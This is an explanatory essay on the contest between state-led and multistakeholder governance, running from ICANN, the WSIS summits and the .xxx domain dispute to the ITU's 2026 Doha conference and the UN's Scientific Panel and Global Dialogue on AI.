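# Multilateral and Multistakeholder Governance: From the Internet Dispute to AI

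## What do the two models mean, and why did they clash at the 2003–05 UN summit?

Multilateral governance and multistakeholder governance are two ways of making rules for matters that cross national borders. In multilateral governance, states decide, usually through a treaty or an intergovernmental body such as the UN, though they may consult others first. In multistakeholder governance, governments, companies, civil society (campaign groups, charities, associations of users) and technical experts all take part in their own right, whether to make rules or only to coordinate their work. The two models clashed at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, when governments disagreed over who should run the internet. Twenty years later, governments are having much the same argument about artificial intelligence.

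The labels are a poor guide to how any particular arrangement works. Raymond and DeNardis (2015), in *Multistakeholderism*, found that multistakeholder governance is much less well defined than multilateralism, because cases differ in who may join and how participants share authority. Malcolm (2015), in *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, complained that organisers of rather closed processes had called them multistakeholder. It is more useful to ask who may take part, who sets the agenda, who decides, and who is bound by the result.

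On those questions, the two models look like the ends of a range. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Multistakeholderism Filling the Global Governance Gap* (2019) calls it "ancillary" when an intergovernmental organisation brings outsiders into its own rule-making. The talks on the UN Cybercrime Convention, where states kept the power to decide, are an example. According to Global Partners Digital's *Opening Multilateralism* (2025), states accredited more than 200 companies, academics and civil society groups as observers but gave them little chance to shape the text.

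In GISWatch's *Cornerstone, Achilles heel or “fake news”?*, an adviser at the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of campaign groups, stresses the difference between taking part in a discussion and sharing in the decision. Her example of shared decision-making is ICANN, the corporation that coordinates the internet's names. A government may also prefer different arrangements at different levels. South Africa, she notes, supports multistakeholder governance at home but wants governments to make international decisions.

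### The root and the contract

The internet moves data without a central exchange, but its naming system has a centre. The domain name system translates readable names into the numerical addresses that machines use. To find an address ending in .fr, a computer has to learn which servers hold the .fr names, and that search starts with the root zone file, which lists every top-level domain (.com, .org, .fr and so on). Whoever controls that file can add an ending and, in principle, remove one, including a country's. A government can block an ending on its own territory, but adding or removing it for everyone requires a change to the root zone file.

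ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, coordinates this list and the internet's numerical addresses. American researchers on government contracts did the work until 1998, when the US Department of Commerce passed it to ICANN, a new Californian non-profit, to keep the work in the private sector. Three arbitrators described ICANN's structure in a 2010 declaration that ICANN (2016) filed as an exhibit in another dispute. Its bylaws barred government officials from the board. Governments instead advised the board through a Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), and the board could depart from that advice if it first looked for a compromise and then gave its reasons.

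The US government could do more than advise ICANN. Its Commerce Department had to authorise every new domain before it entered the root. ICANN also worked under a contract with the department, which the Internet Commerce Association's *ICANN Board Locks Down New gTLD Timeline, Approves .XXX Contract* calls the ultimate source of ICANN's policymaking authority. Other states depended on the root just as heavily but had no such control over it.

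### The .xxx domain

In 2004 a company called ICM Registry applied to run .xxx, a voluntary domain for pornography, after an earlier bid had failed in 2000. Almost anyone could take part in the process, since companies could apply and the public could comment. ICANN set the agenda by opening the application round and writing the criteria, one of which required a clearly defined community behind each domain. Outside evaluators thought ICM failed that test. On 1 June 2005 the board still voted 6–3 to negotiate a contract, with two abstentions and four members absent. In April the chair of the governments' committee had told ICANN that no member had expressed reservations about the current applications, but several members complained in July, after the vote. Brazil's delegate pointed out that the public would assume governments had approved.

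On 11 August, five days before the board expected to vote on the contract, an assistant secretary at the US Commerce Department urged delay in a letter citing nearly 6,000 letters and emails of protest. The Internet Governance Project's *Review of Documents Released under the Freedom of Information Act* (2006), written by researchers based at Syracuse University, traces the US government's change of mind through internal emails that ICM had obtained. In June an official was asking colleagues for talking points on why the domain was a good thing. By mid-August, after a campaign by American religious conservatives, officials were phoning other governments' delegates and urging them to object. The emails are heavily redacted and don't show who ordered the reversal, but they establish that the American letter came before the letter from the chair of the governments' committee, which ICANN and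 the US government both presented as the reason for the delay.

The board voted down a draft contract in May 2006 and rejected the application in March 2007, by nine votes to five. It is unclear how much American pressure affected these decisions. The arbitrators who reviewed the case at ICM's request judged that governments' views had been very influential but not clearly decisive, since a board that had given in to them would have rejected the application much sooner. They also found, by two to one, that the board had departed from its own documented policy when it reopened a criterion it had already treated as met, but their ruling was only advisory.

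ICANN nevertheless changed course. In March 2011 governments warned the board in GAC's *2011-03-18-ICM-1* (2011) that none of them actively supported .xxx, some were emphatically opposed, and some might block it. The directors approved the contract anyway, recording in ICANN's *Approval of ICM Registry Application for .XXX* (2011) that the two sides had found no mutually acceptable solution. Neelie Kroes, a vice-president of the European Commission, asked the Commerce Department to hold the domain back. The Obama administration replied that it disliked the decision but did not think it wise "unilaterally to reverse" it, according to the answer published in Murphy's *Did Europe ask America to block .xxx?* (2011).

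So the board made the decision, but it stood only because one government chose not to overrule it. The decision bound ICM through a contract and affected every network that relied on the common root, which now included .xxx. States remained free to block the domain at home, and Saudi Arabia, India and Kenya had indicated that they might.

### From Geneva to Tunis

The American letter on .xxx arrived three months before the Tunis summit, where other governments intended to challenge this power. The quarrel had already held up the Geneva phase. Less than four weeks before leaders met there in December 2003, the entire draft declaration, WSIS's *Building the Information Society* (2003), was still in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text that is not agreed, although a subcommittee had adopted some of its paragraphs. The leaders settled for saying that the internet's management should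 be "multilateral, transparent and democratic", with the full involvement of governments, business, civil society and international organisations. According to GISWatch, many governments of the global South understood "democratic" as "among states", while North American and Western European governments mostly avoided the word.

The leaders disagreed about whether the existing institutions were suitable, so they asked the UN Secretary-General to appoint a working group and report back before Tunis. The Working Group on Internet Governance had 40 members from government, business and civil society, who took part as equals and in a personal capacity. Its chair, Nitin Desai, had spent a decade running UN summits where the difficulty was persuading governments to let other groups in. In this case, he recalled, engineers and private bodies ran the internet, and governments "(other than one)" were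 outside, looking for a way to gain influence.

The *Report of the Working Group on Internet Governance* (June 2005) defined internet governance as governments, the private sector and civil society, "in their respective roles", together developing and applying shared principles, rules and procedures that shape the internet. William Drake, a member of the working group, later called the "respective roles" clause logically extraneous, though the group had needed it to reach agreement. According to CircleID's *Multistakeholderism and Its Discontents*, another member, Wolfgang Kleinwächter, credited the group with bridging the American preference for private-sector leadership and the Chinese-backed preference for government leadership.

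Members agreed that no single government should have a pre-eminent role, and that a new forum should let all groups discuss internet policy on an equal footing. They could not agree on how oversight should work, so they listed four options.

| Option | New body | Who would decide | Companies and civil society | The US role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Global Internet Council, anchored in the UN | Governments, with ICANN answerable to them | Advisers | Passes to the council |
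| 2 | None, though ICANN's governmental committee might grow stronger | As before | Full and equal part in the forum | No replacement proposed |
| 3 | International Internet Council | Governments in the lead | Advisers | Passes to the council |
| 4 | A policy council, a reformed ICANN linked to the UN, and a forum | Governments on policy, the private sector on technical operation | Observers on policy, equals in the forum | Passes to a committee that the policy council appoints |

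Three of the four options in the Working Group on Internet Governance's report would have replaced American oversight with collective oversight by governments. CircleID's *Working Group on Internet Governance Releases Report* noted at the time that the report came out just after the US government announced that it did not intend to give up control of the root zone file. That left negotiators in Tunis very little room to compromise. Official WSIS records list seven full sessions of the responsible subcommittee between 13 and 15 November 2005, chaired by Pakistani ambassador Masood Khan, with nine rival proposals on the disputed section.

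The summit produced the Tunis Agenda, formally WSIS's *Agenda for the Information Society* (2005). Paragraph 34 adopts the working group's definition nearly unchanged. The definition suits the multistakeholder side because all three groups govern, in their "respective roles", with shared rules. In paragraph 35, the governments assigned those roles. Policy authority over public issues "is the sovereign right of States", while the private sector has an important role "in the technical and economic fields" and civil society has one "especially at community level". With these assignments, "respective roles" reads more like a division of labour in which governments make the policy than like a partnership.

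In paragraph 68 of the Tunis Agenda, governments recognised that they should all have an equal role and responsibility in international internet governance. Taken literally, this was incompatible with US oversight of ICANN, but no clause ended that oversight, and it lasted until 2016. In paragraph 55, governments had also recognised that the existing arrangements worked effectively, with the private sector leading day-to-day operations.

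The compromise on oversight is in paragraph 69, where governments recognised a need for "enhanced cooperation" so that they could carry out their policy responsibilities "on an equal footing". Nobody defined "enhanced cooperation", and paragraph 71 added to the confusion over how it would begin. Its first sentence has the UN Secretary-General starting the process by the end of March 2006, and its next has the "relevant organizations" starting one themselves, with all stakeholders involved. A government that wanted a new intergovernmental body could cite the first sentence, while ICANN's defenders could cite the second and reply that the organisations concerned were already cooperating.

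In paragraph 72, governments created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the working group's proposed forum under a new name. Everyone may take part in it. Governments gave the IGF a long list of subjects to discuss and allowed it to make recommendations "where appropriate", but in paragraph 77 they ruled out any oversight function or binding result.

Both sides could therefore claim that the text supported them. The state-led reading seems stronger on policy, given how flatly paragraph 35 is worded, while ICANN and the engineers have the stronger case on operations. But this division depends on telling policy from operations, and nobody can do that with .xxx. Adding a line to the root zone file is a routine technical act, but whether pornography should have its own domain is a matter of public policy by almost any definition. Paragraph 69 keeps governments out of technical matters only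 where these "do not impact on international public policy issues", an exception wide enough to let them back into most important disputes.

### The case for each model

The case for leaving decisions to states starts from equality. In an intergovernmental body, a small country has the same formal standing as a large one. A minister who agrees to a bad rule also answers to voters, at least in a democracy, while ICANN's directors answer to no electorate. Private management did not keep politics out, either. The Internet Governance Project concluded from the .xxx affair that oversight by one state exposes everyone to that state's domestic politics. The project was arguing against unilateral control rather than for the UN, but its point helps anyone who wants the power shared.

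Critics of the multilateral model fear censorship. Susan Crawford, who dissented when ICANN's board rejected .xxx in 2007, said that the entire point of creating ICANN was to avoid "chokepoint control" by governments, individual or collective. Critics usually worry about authoritarian states, many of which would vote in any UN body through representatives their citizens did not choose. But democracies wanted a say over content too. Sweden objected to .xxx on grounds of gender equality, and Australia said it was strongly opposed. Critics also commonly complain that multilateral governance is slow, and the WSIS talks support them, since two years of negotiation left oversight unsettled. But ICANN was slow too, taking seven years to decide on one domain.

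The best argument for multistakeholder governance is expertise. The people who run networks know which rules will work, and a process open to critics brings out facts that officials and companies might prefer to deal with privately. In GISWatch's example, digital rights groups that dealt directly with social media platforms over content moderation learned where a company put its business model ahead of its commitment to human rights.

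But openness favours those who can afford to attend. The WGIG members had already listed the cost, frequency and location of meetings among the barriers to participation, especially for developing countries. Gleckman's *Multistakeholderism* objects more bluntly that the model is a new way for corporations and their partners to try to govern the world. GISWatch favours the model but lends this objection some support. It concedes that nominal endorsement of the multistakeholder approach in the UN system has tended to raise the influence of corporations and lower that of civil society, because multinationals can pay staff to follow the agencies full time. Accountability is also weak, since ICANN was free to ignore the arbitrators' decision when ICM won its case.

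Defenders of the multistakeholder model answer the charge of corporate capture by arguing that companies can lobby without an open forum. Companies took part in government discussions long before civil society was invited, and in the defenders' view they do the most damage by influencing ministries directly. This is a fair answer to those who would simply return decisions to states. It gives less support to the claim that a multistakeholder body can hold large companies to account, which depends on who makes the final decisions and who is bound by them.

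## How has the contest over the internet gone since 2005?

The Tunis Agenda gave neither side the institution it wanted, so governments took the argument to bodies that already existed. States that wanted more control turned mainly to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, whose 194 member states make its decisions. ICANN and the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes open internet standards, can attend the ITU's main conference as observers, but they have few chances to speak and no vote, according to the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026). Delegates prefer consensus, but states can vote if they can't reach it.

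### Dubai, 2012

The ITU entered the dispute through the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty from 1988, when most international traffic was telephone calls between national operators. In December 2012 governments met in Dubai to revise it. Russia, with China and several Arab states, drafted a proposal that would have given states equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and addresses, but the sponsors withdrew it within days. European phone companies had also wanted content companies to pay for the traffic they sent. Some African and Arab governments took up the idea, but it failed too.

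The final text was much milder. Delegates added one article on network security and another on "unsolicited bulk electronic communications" (spam). They also attached a non-binding resolution on the ITU's part in the internet's development, which repeated the Tunis language about governments' equal role. Opponents argued that nobody can filter spam without inspecting messages, so a treaty commitment to fight it would give censors an excuse. Supporters could reply that the treaty's first article excluded content. On the wording alone, the supporters seem to have had the better case, but opponents also worried that a later conference could build on any article that covered internet traffic.

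The procedure made matters worse. Late one night the chairman asked delegates to raise their nameplates to gauge support for the internet resolution. He then treated it as adopted, while denying he had held a vote. The next day Iran called a formal vote on a line in the preamble about states' right of access to telecommunication services, and won 77 to 33. The United States announced that it would not sign the treaty.

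Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did so on the last day, including China, Russia, Brazil and South Africa. The other 55 included the United States, Japan, Australia and every EU member, but also India and Kenya, and some were only waiting for instructions from home. The majority could not apply the treaty to states that stayed out, which included the home countries of most large internet companies. The 1988 and 2012 versions of the regulations have existed side by side ever since, as an official explained in ICANN's *Geopolitical, Legislative, and Regulatory Developments Update* (2026).

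### Snowden and NETmundial

Six months after Dubai, the United States lost much of its standing as the internet's caretaker. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents that revealed mass surveillance of internet traffic, partly through American companies. Journalists later found evidence in the documents of spying on Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff. The agency tapped cables and obtained data from companies, neither of which required control of the root zone file or supervision of ICANN. The leaks still caused political damage to ICANN, because the case for American oversight had always rested on trust.

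In October 2013 the heads of ICANN and nine other technical organisations called for ICANN to become more international, with all governments taking part on an equal footing. Rousseff and ICANN's president then arranged NETmundial, a meeting Brazil hosted in São Paulo in April 2014. Speakers, including ministers, queued at four microphones, one each for governments, business, civil society, and the technical and academic community, and took turns.

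The participants at NETmundial issued a non-binding joint statement. They criticised mass surveillance in fairly gentle terms and postponed the question of net neutrality (whether network operators may favour some traffic over other traffic), which disappointed many campaigners. Russia and Cuba objected to the result, and India withheld its support. In Tunis, governments had reserved policy authority for states. The NETmundial participants loosened that formula by agreeing to interpret stakeholders' "respective roles" in "a flexible manner", depending on the issue. The meeting showed that governments and other stakeholders could agree on a text in two days, though they did so by avoiding or softening the hardest subjects.

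### ICANN after the American contract

The US Commerce Department had already made the larger concession in March 2014, when it offered to give up its role in the root if the groups around ICANN could design a replacement. It said in advance that it would reject any plan that put governments or an intergovernmental organisation in its place. The United States set this condition unilaterally, and it excluded the three options from 2005 that would have given oversight to governments collectively.

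Planning the end of US oversight took two years. Senator Ted Cruz and other Republicans argued that President Obama was giving the internet away to authoritarian governments, and four American states sued to stop him. A federal judge in Texas turned the states down on 30 September 2016, and the Commerce Department's contract with ICANN lapsed the next day. Changes to the root zone file no longer needed the department's approval. Verisign, an American company, still maintains the file, now under an agreement with ICANN.

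New bylaws replaced the department's supervision with supervision by ICANN's own participants. What ICANN calls the Empowered Community consists of five groups, which represent the makers of policy for generic domains, the managers of country domains, the regional address registries, individual users and governments. Together they can reject a budget, block a change to the bylaws or remove the entire board, and they can go to a California court if the board resists. ICANN also has to obey its independent reviewers, which it did not have to do in the .xxx case.

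Governments also gained somewhat more weight under these rules, though they remain one participant among several and have no veto. If no government formally objects to a piece of their advice, the board now needs a 60 per cent vote to reject it, rather than a simple majority. But governments must stand aside when the other groups challenge a board decision that followed that advice.

Critics of the settlement point out that ICANN is still a Californian corporation, subject to American courts and sanctions law. In April 2020 California's attorney general urged ICANN to block the sale of the company that runs .org to a private equity firm, and about two weeks later the board blocked it. Hundreds of non-profit organisations and thousands of individuals had also objected, so his letter may not have been decisive. But no other country's law officer had comparable authority over ICANN.

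In 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's country domains. Other states had feared the United States having this power. ICANN refused, saying its job was to keep the internet working, not to impose sanctions. If the old US contract with ICANN had still been in force, the request would also have put pressure on the White House. This is probably the best evidence that the 2016 change mattered in practice, and Russia benefited from it despite having long campaigned against ICANN.

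### A permanent forum

Brazil's internet steering committee convened a second NETmundial in April 2024. Participants wrote its main product, the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines, in response to the old complaint that the multistakeholder label was misused. The guidelines describe a good process as one in which organisers allow for differences of power between participants, help weaker groups take part and explain how they used the comments they received. The guidelines also set out steps, from defining the problem and finding the people it affects to drafting and reviewing a result.

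The São Paulo participants treated the two models as complementary. They recommended that intergovernmental negotiators also use the voluntary guidelines to hear from outsiders, without asking states to give up the final decision. That makes the guidelines easier for governments to accept, but it leaves the old dispute unresolved, since a government can follow every step and then ignore what it heard.

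The next major negotiation was WSIS+20, the UN General Assembly's twenty-year review of WSIS. Governments made the decisions, while other groups lobbied them. According to the *WSIS+20 Zero Draft Matrix* from CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy, the Internet Society pressed for steady funding for the IGF and continuous access to the drafting. The Internet Society also advised negotiators to reuse language that states had already agreed on, to avoid reopening old disputes.

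When the review ended in December 2025, states reaffirmed the multistakeholder model and made the IGF permanent. For two decades, the forum had depended on renewals of its mandate. Gahnberg, in *From Commitments to Practice*, welcomed the outcome on the Internet Society's behalf but called the agreement on paper only the beginning. Funding was one reason for caution, because the IGF has relied on voluntary contributions. During the talks, the Internet Society was still warning of a gap in the forum's finances, according to CADE's *Internet Society outlines priorities and remaining gaps in WSIS+20 Revision 1*.

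States also argued over whether the IGF should have a separate track for governments. The idea goes back to 2019, when a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General suggested discussion tracks for particular groups. The panel had listed a lack of actionable outcomes and low attendance by officials from small and developing countries among the IGF's shortcomings. Ministers may be more willing to come if they can talk to one another. Opponents feared that the real discussion would move to the government track, leaving everyone else to attend panels.

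The result was a government dialogue within the forum, due to be held for the first time at the Nairobi meeting in mid-December 2026. Jennifer Chung, who chairs the group that plans the IGF's programme, told the ICANN briefing in May that the dialogue should bring all stakeholders together and was something organisers would "need to get right". She also acknowledged that the forum's work gets nowhere without "very targeted landing spots", meaning institutions that will take up its results. The forum's defenders answer that discussion itself has effects. ICANN and the Internet Society say the forum has contributed to the internet's resilience and reach, though both have an interest in its survival.

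David Souter, who led the writing of a UN report for the review and then advised on the resolution, gave a less favourable assessment in *The World Summit on the Information Society*, a post for the Association for Progressive Communications. He called the resolution largely rhetorical and aspirational, but said nothing more was feasible. He saw obvious limits in mostly keeping a framework from a time when about 15 per cent of people used the internet. He wrote that most international forums now promise to involve all stakeholders, but what they mean by this can be unclear, and large data companies have become much more powerful than the other participants.

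### Artificial intelligence reaches the ITU

At the ITU, meanwhile, states kept returning to the questions that had split them in Dubai. Every four years they hold a plenipotentiary conference, where they elect the agency's leaders and decide what it may work on. At the 2018 conference, also in Dubai, some regions asked for another treaty conference, and some states wanted the ITU to convene talks on a cybersecurity convention. Neither group succeeded. According to Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group that attended, many countries outside the Americas, Europe, Oceania and Japan were dissatisfied with the multistakeholder model. They could not change it, because the ITU works by consensus.

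The same obstacle blocked a resolution on artificial intelligence at that year's conference. The United States, European countries and others all proposed resolutions giving the ITU a formal role, so the idea had support from states that usually resist a larger ITU. But delegates could not agree on how far the role should extend. The ITU continued its informal work on AI, including the AI for Good summit, which it had run since 2017.

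For the 2022 conference in Bucharest, Canada and the United States submitted a draft resolution, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (ITU, 2022), that would keep all the ITU's AI work within its telecommunications mandate. The ITU would study how AI could make telecommunications more efficient, help people get connected and share information. The sponsors noted that other organisations, including the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had already produced guidance on trustworthy AI. European states also submitted a draft, and delegates combined the proposals into Resolution 214, the first the conference had adopted on AI.

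The ITU's AI work then grew well beyond networks. By March 2026 the agency had more than 100 AI activities and had finished or was developing more than 470 AI standards and related publications, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). Many of the standards concern telecommunications, such as using machine learning to manage 5G networks. But the agency was also helping build an AI advice service for small farmers in Lesotho, and it ran courses in which officials drafted five-year plans for governing AI. It shared the secretariat of the UN's new scientific panel on AI and of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments had approved much of this work through other resolutions, so the agency was not simply exceeding its instructions.

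The American position changed sharply during these years. In a proposal published by the ITU (2024), the United States joined Australia and Canada in asking for a new resolution on the agency's AI standards. Two years later, a new American text would reportedly prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics, replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and delete references to shared concerns. Anthony Rutkowski, a consultant who wants to keep Resolution 214, described the text in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*.

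The African, Arab and European regional groups and Australia also each submitted a proposal on Resolution 214, and China, India and Viet Nam submitted one jointly. Rutkowski considered all five modest, so on his account the United States stood apart from its usual allies as well as from China. The EU's ministers wanted the ITU to keep to its mandate too, but in the Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026) they supported its continuing work with other UN agencies on trustworthy AI. Stopping the ITU's governance work would have put its courses for officials at risk, and perhaps its place in the two UN secretariats.

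### Doha, November 2026

The ITU plenipotentiary conference that received these proposals met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. It was the first since WSIS+20, and ICANN officials had called it a test of whether governments would write the General Assembly's endorsement of the multistakeholder model into the ITU's rules.

Governments submitted proposals on the ITU's involvement in the internet's names and numerical addresses, the security of the domain name system and the economics of connecting networks. They also had to decide the future of an ITU working group on internet policy, which only states may join. The group was not allowed to discuss the technical running of the internet. Before the conference, ICANN officials had seen suggestions to lift that restriction and let the group make recommendations. Others wanted to open its membership to everyone.

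Debate over the treaty also resumed. Two days before the opening, a group of African countries filed an amendment to Resolution 146, which governs reviews of the telecommunication regulations, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. An expert group had already completed one review. Some proposals would have reopened negotiations, possibly at a conference in 2028, and others would have ended the reviews permanently. Those who want a single treaty have a reasonable complaint, since two versions of the same rules are awkward for an agency meant to make networks work together. The EU opposed both a new treaty conference and any substantive revision. The Internet Society feared another split like the one in 2012 and treaty rules on matters that technical bodies already handle.

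Governments' decisions on these points are not yet public. The ITU announced on the last day that governments had reached consensus on AI, according to its list of *Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements* (2026). Delegations from 179 states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, which contain the conference's decisions, but the closing announcement did not explain how delegates settled the internet proposals. The agency posted a provisional text of the Final Acts the same day but restricted it to authorised users, as CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reported.

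The fate of the American proposal is therefore also unknown. The ITU has announced AI standards as one of its priorities for the next four years, so its technical work on AI continues, but its work on governance and ethics may or may not have been kept. Little can be inferred from the signatures, because the 21 delegations that attended without signing may have objected to something, left early or lacked the authority to sign. For now, people outside the ITU, who had no vote at the conference, cannot check what governments decided there about the internet's future.

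### Rules made at home

Governments have meanwhile regulated the internet without waiting for a treaty. The EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, covers foreign companies that serve people in Europe and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. A 2019 Russian law requires network operators to install equipment that lets the state filter traffic. India banned the video app TikTok in 2020. ICANN had no authority to block any of these measures.

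In practice, the contest has produced the division between policy and operations that negotiators could not define in Tunis. ICANN, the address registries and the engineers' standards bodies still coordinate names, numbers and protocols. Every attempt up to Doha to move that work to the ITU failed, which is a success for the multistakeholder side. But states decide about content, personal data and competition on their own territory, and most public arguments about the internet are now about those subjects. The IGF discusses all of them but does not settle them.

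The division suits large markets best. A company will change its product to keep its customers in Europe or India, but it may leave a country of two million people rather than follow that country's rules. Small states therefore have less to gain than large ones from regulating alone, and more to gain from an organisation in which each state has one vote. This may help explain why treaty proposals keep returning to the ITU despite the failure of 2012.

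## How have the UN and China built state-led AI governance?

States that wanted a universal forum for AI started from a better position than they had with the internet. ICANN already coordinated the internet's naming system in 2003, so giving the UN a role would have meant taking authority from those who already held it. AI had no such institution, only principles and declarations agreed by small groups of mostly rich countries. Since 2023, the UN has set up a scientific panel and an annual conference open to all its members, and China has founded a new organisation in Shanghai.

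### From an advisory body to a resolution

UN Secretary-General António Guterres began by appointing a mixed group of experts, as Kofi Annan had done for the internet when he held the post during WSIS. In October 2023, Guterres named the High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society and served in a personal capacity. Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for AI, and James Manyika, a Google executive, co-chaired it. Its members included officers of OpenAI and Microsoft, two Chinese academics and a Pakistani digital rights campaigner.

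The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024). Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. The body recommended a scientific panel, like those that already assess climate change and atomic radiation, and a regular policy dialogue based on the panel's work. It also proposed a fund to help poorer countries acquire computing power and skills. It did not ask for an agency that could inspect or license AI systems, but it left that option open.

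Within days, governments committed to the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to a broader UN agreement of 22 September 2024. They reduced the fund to a request that the Secretary-General study voluntary financing. Working out the details took another 11 months. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, many governments of the global South insisted that states should shape the panel, while many Western governments wanted independent experts chosen on merit.

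The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. In it, governments compromised on how to choose the Scientific Panel. The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people, with "due consideration to nominations from Member States", and the Assembly appoints them.

| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
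| Who may take part | 40 experts in a personal capacity, at most two of any nationality or affiliation | All governments, with companies, civil society and technical experts |
| Who sets the agenda | The members, within a remit that governments wrote | Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, whom the Assembly's president appoints |
| Who decides | The members, on the content of their report | Nobody in 2026; governments alone in the talks that follow |
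| Who is bound | Nobody | Nobody |

Governments kept military AI out of both bodies' work and gave neither body its own budget. UN officials have to support them "within existing resources", and help for poorer countries to attend depends on voluntary contributions.

### The Scientific Panel

More than 2,600 people applied to join the Panel. When Guterres sent his list of 40 to the Assembly in February 2026, the United States broke with the consensus of the previous August and voted against the list. Only Paraguay joined it. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with American allies in Europe and Asia voting for it alongside China and Russia. The Assembly accepted the whole list, so the American vote did not change the Panel's membership, but the result showed that the American objection to a UN role in AI had very little support among other governments.

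States therefore appoint the members but do not write or approve the findings. The members elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and published a preliminary report in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises its main points. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15 per cent, and all other countries share the remaining 10 per cent or so. The length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling these agents lag behind. The Panel also counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, most of them voluntary and at company level, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the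 global AI gap?* (2026).

The resolution requires the annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The co-chairs willingly accepted this and declined to recommend policies, arguing that doing so would politicise the evidence. This restraint probably protects the Panel from governments that dislike its conclusions, but it also lets a government accept every finding and do nothing. It has not satisfied everyone, either. Virginia Dignum, who had sat on the Advisory Body, and four co-authors argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report does not establish the Panel's independence.

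### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 attendees, including delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, counts more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. All 193 UN members could attend, but by either count some did not. The United States sent working-level officials, one of whom spoke in favour of adoption and economic growth.

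Companies and civil society took part but had a smaller role than governments. According to the United Nations, those who wanted to speak had to apply in advance and propose a senior speaker. In the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, governments had two hours of the opening plenary and everyone else had one. Non-governmental groups had more room to contribute in the earlier consultations, which drew over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first.

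In the resolution, governments instructed the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, to hold "intergovernmental consultations" to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". The co-chairs must take other groups' contributions into account, but only states will agree on the text, a step the IGF never had. The text will not be binding, but it will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, and diplomats tend to reuse wording that states have already accepted.

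Geneva itself produced no negotiated declaration. Its main product was an 18-page summary that the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released on 8 September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's technology office, lists four areas in which they saw convergence:

- AI's promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks
- the need to narrow gaps in computing power, data and skills
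- human rights, and especially the protection of children
- international cooperation, since no single government or company can govern AI alone

The co-chairs seem to have overstated how far delegations converged on human rights. The EJIL: Talk! analysis of the delegations' statements found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in those from Japan, Türkiye, or the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. The EU, Australia and Uruguay mentioned them explicitly. Silence is weak evidence of opposition, since a government may support human rights and spend its few minutes on something else, but these statements hardly show convergence. According to the analysis, access to AI technology was the one theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments.

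Other observers were divided. At a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised, several participants called the outcome a glass half full, and more than one saw the first real chance for global South governments to influence the direction of AI governance. Others found the talk abstract. In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij attributed the difficulty to the forum's design, because including every country makes it legitimate but also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

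The most practical suggestion in Geneva was probably the "Dialogue of Dialogues", a plan to link existing initiatives without creating a new regulator. Costa Rica wanted a minimum level of compatibility by 2027, and Chatham House thinks this could include shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that other countries can use. Developers in small countries would then not have to prove the same thing under several sets of rules. Chatham House concedes that this work would not constrain the United States or China. The forum may also end before the work is finished, because the Assembly has scheduled only one more Dialogue and can decide on the forum's future during the session that opens in September 2027.

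### China's proposals

China supported the UN's work on AI throughout while drafting its own plans. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work, highlights two of the initiative's principles in its briefing *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. They are respect for national sovereignty when countries deploy AI and the development of AI as a global public good under the UN framework. China also backed talks within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI.

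China released an action plan in July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published an AI plan with very different aims. In Xinhua's translation, the *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that AI "can also be an international public good for the benefit of mankind". CSIS notes that the plan makes the UN the main venue for AI governance and ties rule-making to closing the digital divide. The plan also endorses platforms open to many kinds of participants and encourages companies in different countries to talk to one another. China was thus willing to use multistakeholder language, at least where it did not have to say who would make the final decision.

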